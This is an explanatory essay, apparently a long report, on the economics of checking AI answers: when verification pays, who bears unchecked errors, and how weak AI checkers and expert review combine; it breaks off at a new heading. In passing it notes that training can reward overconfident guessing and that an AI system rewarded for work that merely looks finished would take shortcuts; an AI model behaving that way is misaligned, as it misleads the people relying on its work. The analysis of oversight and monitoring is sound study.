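# When it is rational to verify an AI's answer, and who ends up with unverified answers

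## What it means to check an AI's answer, and why nobody checks everything

Verifying, or checking, an AI system's answer means spending time, money or skill to find out whether it is right before acting on it. People and organisations check some answers and act on the rest without checking. This raises the questions of when a check is worth the time, money or skill it takes, and who ends up with the unchecked answers, in particular whether they tend to be the people with the least money, time or access to experts.

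### One answer and what is at stake

Suppose a tenant comes home to an eviction notice and asks a chatbot how many days remain to file a response with the court. The chatbot gives a number. The tenant can plan around it immediately, spend part of the evening finding the rule on the court's website, pay a lawyer to confirm the deadline, or ignore the chatbot. This example and the dollar figures below are invented.

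Economists call the tenant the *principal*, the person or organisation that relies on an answer and decides whether to check it. The chatbot is the *agent*, which means only that it supplies the work. A paralegal using a chatbot, or a company selling a chatbot's answers, can also be an agent. Six symbols describe the rest of the situation.

| Symbol | Meaning | The tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| ε, error rate | Probability that an answer of a given kind is wrong | 0.05, or one such answer in twenty |
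| V, value | Gain from using a right answer | $400: time to gather documents, and no wages lost in a rush to the courthouse |
| D, damage | Loss from using a wrong answer | $4,000: a missed deadline, a lost case and a forced move |
| c, cost of a check | Everything the checker gives up to check one answer, including time | $30 of time for the website, $250 for the lawyer |
| η, detection rate | Probability that a check catches an error that is there | 0.7 for the website, 0.98 for the lawyer |
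| q, audit probability | Share of answers or reports that a principal checks at random | None yet, since the tenant has only one answer |

V and D together are the stakes. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) uses both letters this way in a model of researchers deciding which papers to ignore, verify or trust. The model gives ignoring a payoff of zero, so V and D measure how much better or worse off a person is than without the answer. A tenant who ignores the chatbot's answer still has to deal with the notice, in whatever way they would have without a chatbot.

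The expected value of a choice is the average result it would bring if the same situation came up many times. It equals the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Acting on the chatbot's number at once has an expected value of (1 − ε)V − εD. For the tenant, that is 0.95 × $400 − 0.05 × $4,000, or $180.

The $180 gain is an average. Nineteen in twenty tenants gain $400 and one loses $4,000, and the average doesn't show whether that one can absorb the loss.

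The detection rate matters because a check can fail. The probability that the answer is wrong and the tenant misses the error when reading the website is ε(1 − η), here 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%. With the lawyer it is 0.1%. Kuhle assumes perfect verification in the main model and treats η as an extension, but notes evidence that even expert referees agree only modestly about the papers they review.

### Honest errors, shortcuts and other people's losses

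Nobody gains from the chatbot's mistake in the case so far, and the mistake is honest in the sense that its probability, ε, is the same whether or not the tenant looks up the rule. Training may have raised ε. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument that most tests of AI models reward guessing over admitting ignorance, which encourages overconfident answers. But that happened before the tenant asked the question, and checking the answer can't change it, so a theory of one person's decision under uncertainty is enough here.

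Now suppose the tenant pays a document-preparation service to find the deadline. An employee there can spend half an hour reading the court's rules, or can save that time by pasting in the chatbot's answer. The employee will probably take the shortcut more often if nobody checks the work, so ε now depends on q. If the manager audits one file in ten, the employee weighs saving half an hour against at most a one-in-ten chance of being caught, and less if the audit misses things. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so analyzing the case requires game theory and contract models such as costly state verification, in which one party knows the facts and the other must spend resources to learn them. The same analysis could apply to an AI system if its training rewarded work that merely looked finished.

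When a housing charity puts the chatbot on its own website, the charity decides how carefully to test the answers and pays for the testing, but the tenant bears the damage if they are wrong. Suppose a wrong deadline costs the charity $50 in complaints and staff time. At an error rate of 5%, the charity expects to lose $2.50 per answer and the tenant $200. A fairly reliable check costing $30 would save the tenant much more than $30 per answer, but it would save the charity at most $2.50. A charity that counts only its own costs will therefore skip the check, even if it is neither careless nor dishonest. A theory of such cases has to distinguish who pays the checking cost c from who suffers the damage D, which a model with a single decision-maker cannot do.

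A real case can combine these problems. Someone who goes to court without a lawyer might rely on a form that a hurried employee filled in using a chatbot's mistaken answer. It still helps to know which problem a proposed remedy addresses. Random audits can discourage the employee's shortcut and catch some of the chatbot's errors, but they don't make the chatbot more accurate.

### Why some answers always go unchecked

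Often a mistake would hardly matter. If the tenant asks the same chatbot for a soup recipe, the expected damage εD is perhaps a few cents, and almost any check takes effort worth more than that. It is sensible to leave such an answer unchecked, and people would waste a great deal of effort if they checked every answer.

The other reason people don't check everything is that their attention is limited. In Kuhle's model, readers have a fixed amount of attention, A, and verifying one paper uses κ units of it, so they can verify at most A/κ papers, no matter how many are written. As AI reduces the effort of writing toward zero, the number of papers grows without limit while the number verified stays the same, so the verified share approaches zero. Similarly, a person who has five hours a week for checking and needs half an hour per answer can check ten answers a week, which is half of twenty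 but only 1% of a thousand.

In this model, the cost of a check is the value of the reader's attention in its next best use (economists call this a shadow price). It rises as the reader has more papers to get through in the same hours. When attention is plentiful, the cost is zero and readers verify everything. The tenant's $30 is a cost of this kind. Reading the court's website is free, but it takes an evening, and the evening is worth more to someone who would otherwise work a second job. Two tenants with the same notice and the same chatbot can therefore face different values of c, even if neither considers hiring a lawyer.

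AI can also make checking easier, and readers may then verify more. Kuhle shows that readers verify a wider range of papers if the attention needed per check falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing a paper. In one scenario, it falls twice as fast, and readers end up verifying every paper. In this model, the range narrows only when writing gets easier faster than checking does. The model covers research papers rather than everyday questions, and it includes no measurements of how fast writing or checking is actually getting easier.

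Organisations run into the same limit and often settle for a partial check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers digital libraries, where an AI system can generate many claims about a collection and staff may be able to inspect only a few. It focuses on the probability that a whole document is reliable given that it passed such a check, which can be well below 100%. Suppose a summary contains thirty statements, one of them false, and a librarian picks three at random and checks them perfectly. The librarian has only a 10% chance of finding the false one. If the librarian misses it, the summary passes, and readers may assume that all of it was checked, although nobody has looked at twenty-seven of its statements.

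### How many people, and how many errors

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure had been 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. If each user received one answer a week that deserved a five-minute check, the checks would take 100 million hours a week, the working time of 2.5 million people on forty-hour weeks.

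*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. Among employed adults, 38% used them for tasks at work, where a mistake may harm an employer or a customer. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they had. People who do not know that an answer came from an AI system cannot easily judge how likely it is to be wrong.

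How often are the answers wrong? No single number exists, and one prominent statistic invites misreading. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines it as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how much a model guesses. It counts only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

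Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) listed 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

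The rate counts wrong guesses as a share of only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the other 42%, so its wrong answers came to about 5% of all questions. The firm's other published scores allow the same calculation for two more models.

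| Model | Guessing rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 21% |

The last column comes closest to ε on this test, because a user who gets no answer has nothing to check. It slightly overstates the share of wrong answers because it leaves out partially correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. A user who can easily check answers might well prefer Opus, while one who has to act on them unchecked may be better off with Carbon, which declines to answer more often. At the end of October, though, Google had released Carbon only to selected users.

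These percentages don't apply directly to the tenant's question. Jackson and colleagues designed the test so that only an expert in the field would know the answers, and they tried the questions on leading models to keep the set hard. The models had no search tools. The current version is harder in one respect, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, compared with 6,000 in the original. A filing deadline is more ordinary, and a chatbot with web access can look for the rule, so the tenant's error rate is probably lower. However, the models were instructed to answer only if confident, and few tenants think to add that to a question, which could make their error rate higher.

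The rates also change quickly from one model to the next. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later GPT-6.2 Astra was back up at 59%. So although the tenant's sum uses 5%, a real tenant would have to estimate that figure, probably from experience with a model that the company has since replaced.

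## Ignore, trust or check: the decision about a single answer

A person with an AI's answer can ignore it, act on it without checking, or check it and act on it only if it passes. Kuhle works out which choice is best for a researcher faced with a new paper. The same algebra applies to a chatbot's answer if we replace the paper's chance of being correct with 1 − ε, the chance that the answer is right.

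### The three payoffs

Ignoring the answer yields zero. Trusting it yields (1 − ε)V − εD, as in the tenant's case. A perfect check yields (1 − ε)V − c, because the user gains V from every right answer, discards every wrong one, and spends c either way.

Checking and trusting bring the same gain from right answers, so the choice between them depends only on whether the check costs less than the damage it prevents. A check beats trust when

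εD > c, or ε > c/D.

A check beats ignoring the answer when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

(1 − ε)V > c, or ε < 1 − c/V.

For a hypothetical answer with V = $100, D = $1,000 and c = $20, the user should trust the answer if the error rate is below 2%, check it if the rate is between 2% and 80%, and ignore it if the rate is above 80%.

| Error rate | Ignore | Trust | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
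| 1% | 0 | 89 | 79 | Trust |
| 2% | 0 | 78 | 78 | Trust or check |
| 5% | 0 | 45 | 75 | Check |
| 10% | 0 | −10 | 70 | Check |
| 50% | 0 | −450 | 30 | Check |
| 80% | 0 | −780 | 0 | Check or ignore |
| 90% | 0 | −890 | −10 | Ignore |

The upper limit is an error rate of 80%. At that rate, a user needs five checks on average to find one right answer, and five checks cost 100, which is what the right answer is worth.

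If checking were impossible, the user would trust answers with an error rate below V/(V + D), here 9.1%, and ignore the rest. A check is most valuable at exactly that point. Trusting and ignoring both pay zero there, while a free, perfect check would pay (1 − ε)V, or about 91. At any other error rate, the user already has a fairly good option without checking, so a check adds less. It follows that no check is worthwhile at any error rate once its cost reaches

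VD/(V + D).

This ceiling is always lower than both V and D. However much damage a wrong answer could do, checking it is never worth more than V, because ignoring the answer also avoids the damage.

Doctors have a rule with the same structure. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* traces it to a 1980 paper by Pauker and colleagues. The doctor does nothing if a disease is unlikely enough, and treats it without further tests if it is likely enough. A test is worthwhile only in between, where its result could change what the doctor does.

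### Higher stakes and imperfect checks

Higher stakes widen the range of error rates at which checking is worthwhile. If V and D both rise tenfold while the check still costs 20, the user should check at any error rate between 0.2% and 98%. If both instead fall tenfold, to 10 and 100, the ceiling on what a check is worth drops to about 9, which is less than the check costs, so the user should never check. If only D rises, to 10,000, the lower threshold falls to 0.2% but the upper one stays at 80%, because a user with a perfect check never suffers the damage.

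Real checks miss things. Kuhle gives the payoff of a check that catches an error with probability η as

(1 − ε)V − ε(1 − η)D − c.

Such a check prevents only the damage from the errors it catches, so checking is better than trusting the answer when εηD > c. With η = 0.7, the lower threshold in the example rises only from 2% to 2.9%, but the upper threshold falls from 80% to 20% because the user now acts on three in ten of the wrong answers. An unreliable check is therefore a poor way to make use of an AI system that is often wrong.

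It also changes what a user should do when the stakes are very high. With a 5% error rate and the 70% check, the user should trust the answer if D is below about 570, check it if D is between 570 and 5,000, and ignore it if D is higher. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives the same pattern for an AI agent that can act on a stored memory, verify it first, or abstain. When the consequences are severe enough, even a memory that has passed an unreliable check is too risky to act on, so there is no point in checking it.

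Checks can also reject right answers. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* accounts for this in medicine by counting both the sick patients a test misses and the healthy patients it wrongly flags. If the 70% check also rejects one right answer in ten, the lower threshold rises again, from 2.9% to 4.2%. False alarms matter most when the AI is accurate, because then nearly all the answers a user checks are right.

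For the tenant with the eviction notice, reading the court's website prevents an expected 0.05 × 0.7 × $4,000 = $140 of damage and takes $30 worth of time, so it raises the expected value of the chatbot's answer from $180 to $290. The lawyer prevents an expected $196 of damage but charges $250, lowering the expected value from $180 to $126. If the lawyer were the only check available, the tenant would do better on average to trust the chatbot, unless its error rate were above 6.4%. These are averages, though, and a tenant who would be ruined by a $4,000 loss has a reason to pay more to reduce the risk.

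The formula undervalues a check that also reveals the right answer. In Kuhle's model, a reader who finds that a paper is wrong gets nothing from it, but a tenant who reads the rule correctly also learns the right deadline. A perfect check of this kind is worth V − c however often the AI is wrong. It beats trust when ε(V + D) > c, which lowers the threshold in the example from 2% to 1.8%. It beats ignoring the answer whenever V exceeds c, so the upper threshold disappears. But if the chatbot is nearly always wrong, the tenant could skip it and just look up the deadline.

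### How a more accurate AI can do more damage

Suppose the AI in the example gradually improves. While its error rate is above 2%, the user checks every answer and, if the check is perfect, never acts on a wrong one. Just below 2%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the user stops. The share of answers that are wrong and acted on then jumps from zero to nearly 2%.

The user is no worse off. For each answer, the user loses the smaller of the checking cost c and the expected damage εD. This loss stays at 20 until the error rate falls to 2%, then declines smoothly as the error rate falls further. But the errors may also harm other people. Suppose each error the user acts on causes 2,000 in damage to others. This is a hypothetical extension of Kuhle's model, which has no such third parties.

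| Error rate | Does the user check? | User's loss per answer | Other people's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2.1% | Yes | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1.9% | No | 19 | 38 | 57 |
| 1% | No | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.67% | No | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 0.5% | No | 5 | 10 | 15 |

When the error rate falls below 2%, the user stops checking and total loss jumps from 20 to about 60. Total loss returns to 20 only when the error rate has fallen to about 0.67%, a third of the rate at which the user stopped checking. A user who bore everyone's losses would keep checking until the error rate fell to 0.67%, so total loss would not jump.

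An imperfect check doesn't make the jump smaller. With η = 0.7, the user stops checking at an error rate of 2.9%, and total loss rises from about 46 to about 86, the same jump of 40 as with a perfect check. In general, the jump equals c times the ratio of other people's damage to the user's own. It is therefore larger when checks are expensive or the user bears little of the damage.

The jump depends on users checking either every answer of a given kind or none. That is the best policy in this model because the same choice is right for all answers with the same error rate and stakes. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes a similar principle for factories, W. Edwards Deming's "all-or-none rule". Under certain assumptions, a factory minimizes its total cost by inspecting either every part from a supplier or none.

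But many checks can be more or less thorough, and then the jump can disappear. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how many minutes to spend reading an AI's draft. If the draft contains an error, finding it takes five minutes on average. Repairing it takes ten minutes, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. The worker should keep reading until the chance that they have missed an error falls to 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. Beyond that point, another minute of reading saves less than a minute of later trouble.

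A worker who knows the AI's error rate lets through the same 0.85% whether 30% or 2% of drafts contain an error, so a better AI only reduces the time the worker spends reading. Once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, the worker stops reading, and the errors that get through decline smoothly as the AI improves further.

Lijo then tested an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked short financial briefs against company filings. Its instructions gave the drafter's error rate and counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Nine lookups covered every line, so a full check saved time on average at error rates above 4.5%. In 96% of 120 reviews, the reviewer made either nine lookups or none. At a stated error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three-quarters of the reviews, and at 10% or above it always checked every line. Partial checks would have been useful,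 since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. The sudden switch in the simple model therefore describes this reviewer fairly well, although Lijo says the result is not direct evidence about people.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, find another way greater accuracy can leave people worse off. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to the general knowledge that others use. Accurate AI advice makes that effort less worthwhile, and if people cut back enough, this shared knowledge shrinks. As Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, the result depends on how sharply effort falls as AI improves, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate. Like the jump in the example, the loss of knowledge arises because people ignore the harm to others when deciding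 how much effort to make.

### More answers than time to check them

The examples above hold c fixed, but c rises when there are more answers to check in the same amount of time. Suppose a user has time for ten checks a week, and each answer is worth V = 100 if right and causes a loss of D = 1,000 if wrong. The answers' error rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the user knows the rate for each one. With only ten answers a week, c is zero and the user checks them all. With more, c rises until exactly ten answers are still worth checking.

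| Answers a week | Cost of a check, c | Error rates worth checking | Share of answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% to 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 45 | 4.5% to 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 82 | 8.2% to 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 9% to 10% | 1% |

As the number of answers grows, the range of error rates at which the user checks answers narrows from both sides toward 9.1%, where trusting and ignoring an answer have the same expected value. With twenty answers a week, the user checks answers with an error rate of 5% or 30%. With a hundred, the user trusts those with a 5% error rate, and so acts on more errors, and ignores those with a 30% error rate, although they are right 70% of the time.

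This simplifies Kuhle's model, in which authors decide how many papers to write and write more when readers use their work. The full model gives the same result. When writing takes almost no effort, readers trust authors above a certain reputation, ignore everyone else, and check almost nobody. Kuhle compares this with academic journals, citing an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its Nobel-winning author, compared with 65% when the same paper listed only a junior co-author. For AI answers, the reputation of the model or the company behind it would take the place of the author's reputation.

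The range widens again if the effort of checking falls by a larger proportion than the effort of writing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the opposite is happening, because computing power and accumulated knowledge rapidly reduce the cost of producing work, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts keep the cost of verifying it high. This argument is theoretical, and the balance probably differs between tasks. A programmer can test some code in seconds, but nobody can quickly confirm that a ten-year business plan was sound. Having an AI read for people saves attention too, but Kuhle shows that this can fail when AI systems share the same errors.

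Kuhle's model fits editors and managers who receive AI-written work from other people better than it fits someone asking a chatbot questions. In the model, authors gain from writing papers even if nobody reads them, so readers cannot limit how many are written. Editors and managers are in much the same position, but a chatbot user can ask fewer questions or save their checks for the answers that matter most.

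In Kuhle's model, readers sensibly trust some of the papers they lack time to check and ignore the others. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates people with a limited budget of effort reading online answers, some written by humans and some by AI. When too little effort is left, these simulated users accept answers they would have preferred to check. They checked 34.5% of answers, compared with 70.2% when Zerhoudi removed the limit. If real people behave this way, a shortage of attention leads to too much trust rather than a mixture of trust and neglect.

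### Choosing without knowing the error rate

The rule's most serious weakness is that it requires the user to know ε. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,503 US adults surveyed in May 2025 said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. "Sometimes" could mean 1% or 30%. In the example with V = 100 and D = 1,000, the user should trust the answer at 1% and check it at 30%.

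Overestimating the error rate usually does less harm than underestimating it. A user who checks when trusting would have been better loses at most c, or 20. A user who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 30% will trust the answer and face an expected damage of 300, which a check would have avoided for 20. Overestimating can also lead to a large loss if the user ignores the answer altogether. Ignoring answers with an error rate of only 1% gives up an expected gain of 89 each time.

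Lijo tested the effect of a mistaken belief by telling the AI reviewer that the drafter erred 3% of the time when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When it was given the true rate, it made at least one lookup in every review, and no wrong figures got through. Based on the time values in its instructions, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage. Warning the reviewer to treat such track records as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

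A user could estimate ε by checking a run of answers, but showing that errors are rare takes many checks. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors in k checks would be 0.98 to the power k, which falls below 5% only after 149 checks. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the threshold, an approximation Lijo also gives. In the example, 149 checks would cost 2,980, and a single error among them would mean more were needed. The result would also apply only to that kind of question and that version of the model. The tenant can't afford such a test, though an organisation with thousands of similar documents can.

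People also learn little from ordinary use once they stop checking, so someone who stops too early gets little of the evidence that would correct the mistake. They may never find out that an answer they acted on was wrong, or may suffer a loss months later without connecting it to the chatbot. Zerhoudi's simulation reflects this by giving an unchecked answer only 0.3 times the weight of a checked one when users update their trust. The figure is an assumption, but it seems right that unchecked answers should count for less.

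People would not need an exact error rate if wrong answers looked wrong. Suppose 1.5% of answers are wrong, which is below the 2% threshold. A user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones trusts them all and loses an average of 15 per answer. Now suppose one answer in ten looks odd, and these include all the errors. The odd-looking answers have an error rate of 15%, so the user checks them and trusts the rest. The average loss falls from 15 to 2.

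Many AI errors are not obvious. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 responses from people's conversations with AI models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number slightly off or an invented book title attributed to a real author. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

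Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how well people judge AI answers they cannot check. They showed high school graduates answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgment. Participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, but also of wrong ones from about 53% to 58%. Arguments both for and against the answer raised accuracy to 60.4%. The groups had only 25 people each, and the researchers deliberately chose problems that participants probably couldn't solve.

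People notice more errors on more familiar subjects. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people medical advice from a chatbot, including five inaccurate responses. Depending on the inaccurate response, between 42% and 77% of participants disagreed that it was accurate, between 11% and 36% agreed, and the rest were neutral. The study was exploratory, and the researchers judged the accuracy of the advice themselves without asking a clinician. Still, participants had some basis for doubting the inaccurate responses.

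In principle, a user could decide which answers to check by looking at the AI system's stated confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law and counted wrong verdicts with a stated confidence of at least nine out of ten. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. A user who checked only answers with lower stated confidence would have missed all of these errors. Finding out whether a model's stated confidence is reliable also requires checking. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that this takes at least on the order of 1/ε answers already known to be right or wrong, where ε is the model's error rate, so more of them are needed as errors become rarer.

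*The Checking Problem* (2026) recommends that companies choosing a system ask whether it can detect its own errors and whether its citations are traceable, instead of asking how accurate it is. The paper suggests running the same input three times and confirming that the cited passages exist, both of which cost almost nothing. Either test can give a user a reason to look more closely at a particular answer. But a model can repeat the same mistake three times, and a real passage may not support the claim that cites it.

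## What a check costs and how much it catches

The rule for a single answer takes the cost of a check, c, and its detection rate, η, as given. Both vary widely from task to task, and η is hard to know when the checker is another AI system.

### Why some checks take seconds and others take hours

Opening a link to see whether a cited case exists takes seconds, as does running a piece of code. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) contrasts such tasks with translation, where a careful checker more or less has to translate the passage again. Pulling a number from each of a million badly formatted documents is similar, because the checker has to open each document and find the number again. In these cases c is close to the cost of doing the work without AI.

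Answers to search tasks often take little effort to check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of identifying a video game from a list of clues. Finding the game can take many searches, but confirming a suggested title takes only a few, and the gap grows as the task gets harder.

Some checks that take little effort test less than the user cares about. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) lists checking that code passes a specific test as easy, but checking that it does everything its specification requires as hard. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing it, because the reviewer must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it.

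Across a broad range of office work, checking an AI's answer takes less time and money than doing the task, but still a substantial amount of both. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals reported needing 404 minutes on average to do a task, worth $361 at typical wages. Reviewing an AI's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the professionals. But if a professional reviewed each attempt and redid the task whenever the AI's version was not better than a professional's, this was only 1.12 times faster than working without AI.

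Newer models' work would need fewer repairs, so that last figure is out of date. The review time matters more. Lijo calculates that even if GPT-5's work had always passed, the speedup could not have exceeded 3.6 times, because someone would still have spent 109 minutes reading it.

In medicine, a full check can mean repeating the whole job. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated patient record, and GPT-4 summarized one in 16 seconds. To be sure the summary left nothing out, a clinician still has to read the record. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician who received an AI-written discharge summary that listed the patient's medicines but not the reasons for an unusual combination of painkillers. Nothing on the page looked wrong, and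 only someone who noticed the gap would have looked for the reasons. Checking a diagnosis can take even more work if a second doctor has to examine the patient.

In the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), legal scholar Yuvaraj hypothesizes that the effort of verifying AI's output will cancel any gain in efficiency, leaving AI of negligible value for many legal tasks. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that he has no new evidence for this. The hypothesis seems plausible for a litigation strategy, which a lawyer can judge only after learning the facts and the law, but much less plausible for a list of citations.

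The cost also depends on who is checking. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) lists the checker's expertise as one influence, along with the novelty of the work, the available evidence and the consequences of relying on it. A housing lawyer might confirm the tenant's filing deadline from memory. Users can lower c a little by asking for a way to verify the answer along with the answer itself, as Cunningham recommends. Programmers do this when they request tests with their code, but those tests come from the same system as the code and may share the code's mistakes.

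### Using a cheap check to decide when to pay for a better one

A weak check, such as asking a second model, is cheaper but less reliable than a strong check, such as an expert's review. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out how to combine the two in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. The weak check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the strong check, whose verdict it follows.

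The thresholds come from the same comparison as the choice between ignoring, trusting and checking. Suppose the scores are *calibrated*, so that 90% of the answers scoring 0.9 are right. Accepting an answer with score w then brings an expected loss of (1 − w)D, rejecting it gives up an expected gain of wV, and the strong check costs c. With V = 100, D = 1,000 and c = 20, the system should accept answers above 0.98, reject those below 0.20 and run the strong check on the rest. Kiyani and colleagues use penalty weights in place of V and D, but the structure is the same.

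A weak check saves work only if its scores are *sharp* (often close to 0 or 1) as well as calibrated. If 95% of answers are right and the weak check scores every answer 0.95, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but every answer still goes to the strong check.

*The Checking Problem* shows how much such a signal can be worth to a company. When a tool gave no indication of its confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping any of its output and had to review all of it. Requiring the tool to give citations and state its confidence cut the share they reviewed to 49%, and errors stayed within the set limit in 17 of 20 configurations. When the tool also had to check its own answers, the share fell only to 44%. That version took 2.3 times as long and was the only one that exceeded the error limit.

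Nobody knows in advance whether a weak check's scores are calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed a method that learns the thresholds as it goes. The user sets α, the maximum share of wrong answers the system may accept, and β, the maximum share of right answers it may reject. When a strong check finds a wrong answer, the method raises the upper threshold if the answer scored above it and lowers the threshold slightly if the answer scored below it. The method uses right answers to adjust the lower threshold in a similar way.

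The method also sends a random share q of the answers it accepts or rejects on their score to the strong check. Otherwise it would fail, because it would never detect that some accepted answers were wrong. It gives the results of these random checks extra weight to account for the answers it did not check.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of wrong answers accepted stays below α plus a margin, and the share of right answers rejected stays below β plus a margin. The proof assumes nothing about the questions, the AI model or the quality of the weak check. But the margin can be wide. Its main term is

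√(2 ln(4/δ) / (qN)),

where N is the number of wrong answers so far (or right answers, for the limit β) and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With q = 10% and δ = 5%, the margin on α is about 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. At an error rate of 2%, 100,000 wrong answers means five million answers in total. The proof is therefore of more use to a company with millions of users than to a small law office, although in the experiments both error rates did settle near their targets of 15%.

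One experiment had a model solve small Sudoku puzzles digit by digit.

| Method | Accuracy | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak checks only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both limits at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With both limits at 1%, the method used 46% fewer strong checks than checking every step and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. It saved less on the hardest problems in a standard set of mathematics questions, where the weak scores were less decisive. On those problems, it used an average of 2 strong checks each instead of 2.8, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

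The framework treats the strong check's verdict as the truth, but many experts are less reliable than that. In *GDPval*, experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed only 71% of the time. The limits also hold only on average. A system could stay within a 5% limit overall while accepting a much larger share of the wrong answers about, say, eviction law.

### What a good checker leaves behind

Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong, an error rate of 2%. An AI checker catches 90% of the wrong answers and passes 90% of the right ones. It flags 180 wrong answers and 980 right ones, or 11.6% of the total. Only about 16% of the flagged answers are wrong, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. About 0.23% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

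Suppose the AI checker misses half of the errors it would otherwise catch because it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. The table compares the two cases, assuming that V = 100, D = 1,000, the AI checker costs nothing, and a perfect strong check costs 20 per flagged answer.

| | Checker with separate errors | Checker blind to half |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Right answers flagged | 980 | 980 |
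| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 16% | 8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 8,840 (0.23%) | 110 of 8,930 (1.2%) |
| Average loss per answer | 4.3 | 13.1 |

Without the AI checker, the user would lose 20 per answer, either by trusting everything or by paying for a strong check on everything. So even the half-blind checker is worth using. The danger is in overestimating it. If a wrong answer cost 5,000, a strong check would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.4%. A user who thought that only 0.23% of the accepted answers were wrong would trust them, even though the actual rate was 1.2% and they needed a strong check.

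The problem is hard to see from the number of flags, since the good checker flags 1,160 answers and the half-blind one flags 1,070. To tell them apart, someone has to run strong checks on answers the checker accepted.

### When models make the same mistakes

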